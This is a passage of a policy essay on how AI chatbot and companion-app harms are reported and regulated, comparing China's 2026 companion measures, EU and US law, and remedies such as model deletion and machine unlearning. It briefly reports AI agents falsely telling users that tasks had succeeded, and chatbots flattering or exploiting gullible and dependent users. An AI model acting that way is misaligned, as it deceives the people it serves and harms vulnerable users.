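Public databases, run from outside the companies, also collect incidents. The OECD's monitor uses language models to find cases in international news, and holds more than 17,000 incidents according to Rowe and colleagues. The AI Incident Database has over 1,600 reports from news, industry and academic sources. These collections can reveal that several products share a fault, but a private conversation about medication rarely becomes news. The databases also record failures after the fact, as Jorgensen and colleagues point out, and don't explain how the organisation was supposed to prevent them.

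Social media posts can fill some of the gap. Rowe and colleagues note that these posts include people harmed by a product they don't use, such as patients whose doctors enter their details into a chatbot. Their categories also include the lack of a human to appeal to, which a company is unlikely to discover through a complaint form if nobody answers the complaints. But a typical post doesn't include the model version, system prompt or full conversation, so a developer can use it to decide where to look but then has to reproduce the fault.

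Complaints and posts don't reveal harm that users haven't noticed. Some of the Reddit users described AI agents that confidently reported success when they had failed. One agent repeatedly told a user that a system was fully set up, and only when the user tested it did they discover that the agent had never built part of it. Developers therefore also need to check a sample of tasks that nobody has complained about.

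A workable complaint channel would give the tenant a case number and, with her permission, preserve her conversation and a record of the version of each component involved. Someone outside the team that built the feature should decide how urgent the case is, because that team has a reason to blame the user. Reports of danger to life should reach a person who can switch the feature off that day. When the investigation ends, the company should tell the tenant what it found and warn other users who received the same false statute, since some may be about to send it to their landlords.

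## Legal duties and remedies at each stage

China's Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, require AI companion services to have a working complaint channel. China's internet regulator and four other government bodies adopted the measures on 10 April 2026. They are the fullest example so far of a law that covers an interactive AI system from its training data to its users' complaints. European and American laws cover some of the same stages, often for different products.

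The law firm City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) translates all 32 articles of China's interim measures on human-like interactive AI services into Japanese. Under Article 2, the measures apply to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to offer the public in China ongoing emotional interaction. Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research tools are exempt unless they involve such interaction. The measures therefore don't cover the tenant's letter to her landlord, but they might cover the same chatbot if she also confided in it every night. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* points out that the text gives no clear way to classify such products and leaves much of the judgement to providers.

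| Law | Whom it binds | From when | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's companion measures | Providers of ongoing emotional interaction, and app stores that list them | 15 July 2026 | Work assistants, customer service and similar tools |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Organisations that use personal data, including foreign ones serving people in the EU | 25 May 2018 | Anonymous data |
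| EU AI Act, training data summaries | Developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then | Individual documents |
| EU AI Act, data quality and monitoring | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Most chatbots and companions |
| US children's privacy rule, as amended | Online services that are aimed at under-13s or know they have them as users | 22 April 2026 for most new duties | Teenagers and adults |
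| California's training data law, AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians | 1 January 2026 | Any standard of data quality |
| California's companion law, SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | 1 January 2026 | Customer service and productivity tools; training data |
| New York's companion law | Operators of AI companions | 5 November 2025 | Training data |

The AI Act's high-risk category covers uses such as screening job applicants and marking exams. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to the dates in the table, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A general chatbot does not become high-risk just because someone asks it about health or tenancy law.

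### Collecting conversations

Under Article 16 of the Chinese measures, a provider needs a user's separate consent to train on interaction data that counts as sensitive personal information. Separate consent means agreeing to this particular use rather than to a long set of terms. The December 2025 draft required separate consent for training on any interaction data, sensitive or not, according to the unofficial translation in Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*

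Chinese developers usually train on users' chats by default and let them opt out, as national standards allow. Geopolitechs objected that a rule requiring separate consent would make the data "almost impossible to obtain", although users' reactions are among the most valuable signals for improving a model. In *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, Singer and Sheehan (2026) correctly predicted that the regulator might soften this rule. Geopolitechs' objection also undermines the opt-out rule, because it implies that most users would refuse if asked.

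The narrower rule is also harder to apply. Suppose a man tells his companion app that he has quarrelled with his sister and started taking antidepressants. Chinese privacy law treats health data as sensitive, along with religion, financial accounts, location and all data about children under 14. The provider therefore needs separate consent for the information about antidepressants, but perhaps not for the quarrel. It has to either sort conversations with software that will miss some sensitive ones, or leave out any conversation that might be sensitive.

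In the EU, the GDPR requires a legal basis for each use of personal data and generally limits later uses to purposes compatible with the original one. Consent is one such basis, but leaving a switch already set to "On" does not count as consent. A company that trains on user data by default therefore usually relies on its "legitimate interests". Its users' interests must not outweigh these, and users can object. In May 2025 an appeal court in Cologne, Germany, accepted legitimate interests as a basis in interim proceedings and refused to stop Meta from training on public Facebook and Instagram posts. For data about health, religion or sexuality, a company generally needs explicit consent or another specific exception.

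Italy's data protection authority applied these rules to Luka, the US company behind the companion app Replika. It blocked the app from using Italians' data in February 2023 and fined Luka €5 million in April 2025. The authority found that Luka had not properly identified a legal basis for its uses of data, had given users an inadequate privacy notice and had no effective age checks, although Luka said it excluded minors. The authority opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained the model, so the fine did not settle whether the training was lawful. Luka could challenge the decision in court. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) still listed the fine among the sector's penalties in August 2026.

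The US has no general federal law requiring consent to train on adults' chats. The FTC, its consumer protection agency, can act if a company deceives its users or treats them unfairly, and it enforces a stricter rule on data from children under 13. The amended rule bars companies from keeping children's data indefinitely, as Amazon was accused of doing with Alexa. In the FTC's view, a company also needs a parent's separate consent before giving a child's data to another company to train AI.

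Selling a company raises a similar problem. *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* reports that a bidder in bankruptcy proceedings has offered $10 million for a package including the companion app Character.AI and its users' chat histories, on condition that nobody has to ask users for permission again. The only source for this is Brinsa's blog. Article 16 of the Chinese measures would prohibit a provider from handing over such chats without users' explicit consent unless another law allowed it.

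### Training data and labels

Article 11 of the Chinese measures requires providers to use lawfully obtained training data, clean and label it, make it more diverse, guard against poisoning, check the safety of synthetic data and inspect the data regularly. The data must also conform to "socialist core values", so the article serves censorship as well as safety. The draft required sources to be both lawful and traceable, which would have helped people trace a false claim to its source, but the final article drops the word "traceable".

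For labelling, Article 11 refers to existing national rules. China's 2023 regulation on generative AI requires developers to write clear labelling guidelines, train raters and check samples of their labels for accuracy. These duties would do more to prevent vague instructions and careless rating than harmful guidelines, such as Meta's on romantic chats with children.

The AI Act's Article 10 sets broader standards for high-risk systems. Providers must document their data's origin and original purpose, how they labelled and cleaned it, and what they assumed it measured. They must also check it for biases and gaps, and ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the system will affect. Such a check could have revealed the shortage of Black speakers that researchers suspected in speech recognition data, but Article 10 does not cover ordinary voice assistants because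 they are not high-risk systems. Developers of chatbots that are not high-risk can decide for themselves whose preferences to collect and how to combine them.

Most large chatbots come under the AI Act's rule on training data summaries. Developers use the European Commission's template to describe their main sources, list the most heavily scraped web domains and state whether they used data from their users. California's AB 2013 requires similar information, including whether datasets contain personal information and what types of labels they use. The tenant could not learn from either summary whether the developer trained on her chat.

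xAI sued to block the California law in December 2025, arguing that it would expose trade secrets and force the company to speak. Competitors could learn something from a detailed list of datasets, especially if it named a source they had overlooked. But the law asks for a "high-level summary", which need not reveal the exact mixture or the filter settings. A vague summary protects these secrets at the cost of being less useful to outsiders, so a better compromise would be to show the details to a regulator in confidence.

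### Training a system to please its users

Article 8 of the Chinese measures forbids providers from catering excessively to users in ways that induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage their real relationships. Article 10 also forbids them from making dependence, or the replacement of human company, a goal of the service. A company that rewarded its model for keeping lonely people talking would struggle to justify this under Article 10. But the measures don't define "excessively" or specify which user signals a developer may train on.

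The measures also identify vulnerable people mainly by age. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) argues that the law should consider a person's mental condition too. That would better fit the evidence from simulated users, since the chatbot in those experiments harmed users it recognised as gullible or dependent, whatever their age. However, a company would then have to infer from users' chats who is mentally ill, which would create another sensitive record.

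Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques, or exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability, in ways that distort people's behaviour and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies to every kind of AI system, but most everyday flattery would probably not meet these conditions.

American state laws focus on minors and users in crisis. Just Security reports that California and New York require companion chatbots to disclose that they are machines and to have procedures for suicidal users. California also requires them to remind known minors every three hours to take a break, while China requires a reminder every two hours for all users. From 1 January 2027, Oregon and Washington will restrict certain manipulative tactics aimed at minors, such as messages that simulate abandonment. Duball reports in *China's regulation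 on AI companions takes force* that the EU's duty to tell people they are talking to a machine began on 2 August 2026.

The Chinese rules had an immediate effect. Tencent's Yuanbao shut down its user-built personas on 30 June, and Doubao and Qwen, the country's two largest consumer AI apps, did the same around 15 July. Just Security describes relieved parents, and users mourning personas modelled on dead relatives. ByteDance directed Doubao's users to its companion app Maoxiang, whose privacy policy said only that it "may" verify ages. Smaller apps kept running. The rules may therefore have moved some dependent users to other companions without making those companions safer.

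In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a paper from the Washington think tank ITIF, Ambrose (2026) argues against many of the American proposals. State legislators have introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills, and she warns that a patchwork of laws would be expensive to comply with and would do little to protect children. She also considers age verification and blanket bans ineffective, and prefers parental controls, transparency and safeguards against documented harms.

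Children in China can register with an adult's identity or phone number despite a national ID system, which gives some support to her doubts about age checks. The patchwork argument is weaker where state laws overlap, because a company can use one disclosure and one crisis procedure that satisfy the strictest state. It can't do this if two laws conflict. Parental controls don't help a dependent adult.

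### Release, monitoring and complaints

Chinese providers must assess the safety of a companion service before launching it or adding related features, and send the report to the provincial internet regulator. Under Article 22, they must do so again if new technology significantly changes the service, or if it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones. Article 23 lists what the assessment must examine:

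- safety measures and the handling of training data
- responses to users in crisis, and protection for minors and older people
- the number of users, their ages and how long they use the service
- complaints, and the repair of serious problems found earlier

The provider carries out this assessment itself, and according to Just Security, emotional dependence is not a separate item in it. Another gap is that if a provider misjudges an update as minor, as OpenAI did in April 2025, it might not assess the service again.

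The final measures require less of providers in a crisis than the draft did. The draft required a human to take over a conversation if a user explicitly proposed suicide or self-harm. Singer and Sheehan cite the legal scholar Jeremy Daum's concern that a stranger suddenly joining a seemingly private chat could make matters worse. The final Article 13 requires the provider to intervene, for example by offering help, and to contact a guardian or emergency contact.

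In the EU, providers of high-risk systems will have to collect and analyse data on how their products perform after release, and report serious incidents. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have to track and report serious incidents such as deaths, but a letter that costs a tenant her deposit would not count as one.

The US has investigated companion chatbots more than it has regulated them. In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test their chatbots, make money from engagement and use what people tell the chatbots. PPC Land's *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures* says the companies also had to supply monthly figures on reports about their chatbots' outputs. These figures could show whether a new version led to more complaints.

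The FTC conducted the inquiry under a power meant for studies rather than law enforcement. According to Just Security, the inquiry had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action by August 2026. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* describes demands the agency issued in October 2026. These appear to belong to a separate investigation, since Anthropic was not among the seven companies in the earlier inquiry.

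Article 21 of the Chinese measures is more specific about complaints than most company policies. Providers must offer an easy way to complain, publish the procedure and a deadline for replying, and tell the person the result. They choose the deadline themselves. The article doesn't require them to preserve the conversation or investigate the cause, so a provider could reply on time without learning why the fault occurred.

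### What each remedy can undo

Suppose a company trained a chatbot on the tenant's chat without the right to do so, and the chatbot gave her address to a stranger. The remedies would affect different parts of the problem.

| Remedy | The stored chat | The trained model | The tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Stays | Unchanged | Gets nothing, since the state keeps the money |
| Deleting the data | Gone | Can still reveal her address | Has less to fear from a future leak |
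| Deleting the model | Stays unless the order covers it | Gone, apart from copies elsewhere | Is safe from that model, but the stranger still has the address |
| Machine unlearning | Stays unless the order covers it | Less likely to reveal her address | Depends on how well the method worked |
| Damages | Stays | Unchanged | Gets compensation |

**Fines** work only by deterring future violations, so their size matters. The draft of the Chinese measures contained no fines of its own. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the ordinary maximum under the final measures at 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), rising to 200,000 yuan if a violation harms someone's life or health. For an app with Doubao's 345 million monthly users, even the higher maximum is less than a thousandth of a yuan per user.

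However, these amounts apply only where no other law sets a penalty, and China's privacy law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover. Regulators can also suspend a service, and app stores must check its safety assessment before listing it. Large companies probably worry more about losing access to the market than about a $30,000 fine. In Europe, the maximum fine for serious GDPR violations is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

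**Deleting data** is the simplest order to carry out, and it prevents later leaks and further training. But the company still benefits from any model it has already trained on the data, so the FTC has sometimes ordered companies to delete the models too.

In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete face recognition models and algorithms built from its users' photos. The FTC had alleged that Everalbum misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of users who had deactivated their accounts. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to delete algorithms derived from data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without parents' consent. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a similar order over its face recognition system in 2023. All three cases ended in settlements, and none involved a general-purpose chatbot.

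European regulators may also order the deletion of an unlawfully trained model if lesser measures are not enough, according to a December 2024 opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. The Board added that unlawful training need not affect the later use of a model that is anonymous. Given the evidence on memorisation, a chatbot developer would have to test whether its model is anonymous.

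Developers can reasonably object that deleting a chatbot used by hundreds of millions of people would be disproportionate if a few thousand of its training chats were unlawful. How much training they would have to repeat depends on when the chats were added. A company that used them only in fine-tuning can return to the pretrained copy and repeat the later stages without them, but one that mixed them into trillions of words of web text has to start again. Developers who use customers' chats should therefore add them late and keep a copy of the model from before they were added. Even then, deletion can't remove the copies of open models that people have downloaded, and other models may have learned from the deleted model's answers.

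**Machine unlearning** is meant to remove the influence of chosen data without retraining the whole model. In *Machine Unlearning* (2019), Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues divided the training data into separate parts, trained a model on each and combined their predictions. To remove one record, they retrained only the model trained on it. On one dataset of shopping records, this was 4.63 times as fast as retraining everything. The method guarantees that the record's influence is removed, but the developer has to design the system this way from the start, and each model learns from less data.

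For an existing chatbot, researchers use approximate methods that adjust its parameters to make the unwanted text less likely, while trying to preserve its other abilities. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested such methods in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. Methods designed to protect the model's usefulness left 21% of the targeted knowledge in place. When the researchers then compressed the model by rounding its parameters, which companies often do to save memory, the figure rose to 83%. Unlearning had changed the parameters so little that rounding cancelled many of the changes.

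A regulator that accepts unlearning as a remedy should therefore test the version that users will receive, including with unusual requests, and check that it doesn't expose other people's details instead. Blocking the tenant's address in the chatbot's output takes less work than unlearning and protects her in ordinary use, but the address may remain in the model.

Unlearning is a poor remedy for sycophancy. A model's tendency to flatter users can come from thousands of ratings and the weight the developer gave them, unlike a memorised address, which may come from a handful of documents. Removing one user's thumbs-up would change almost nothing. The developer would have to correct the reward and repeat the training that used it.

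Of these remedies, only **damages** compensate the person harmed. California's SB 243 lets an injured user sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. Mills reports settlements in five wrongful-death cases against companion platforms. A settlement pays a family sooner than a trial would, but no court decides whether the training data, the design or something else caused the death. The families suing OpenAI over ChatGPT may face the same choice.

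It is difficult to prove what caused the harm without seeing the training records. An EU directive on defective products, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, lets courts order companies to disclose relevant evidence. If a company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the company may contest this. The directive covers medically recognised psychological harm, so it could help someone whose companion app worsened an illness. It does not cover purely financial losses such as the tenant's deposit. She would have to rely on contract law or her country's other liability rules to recover that.
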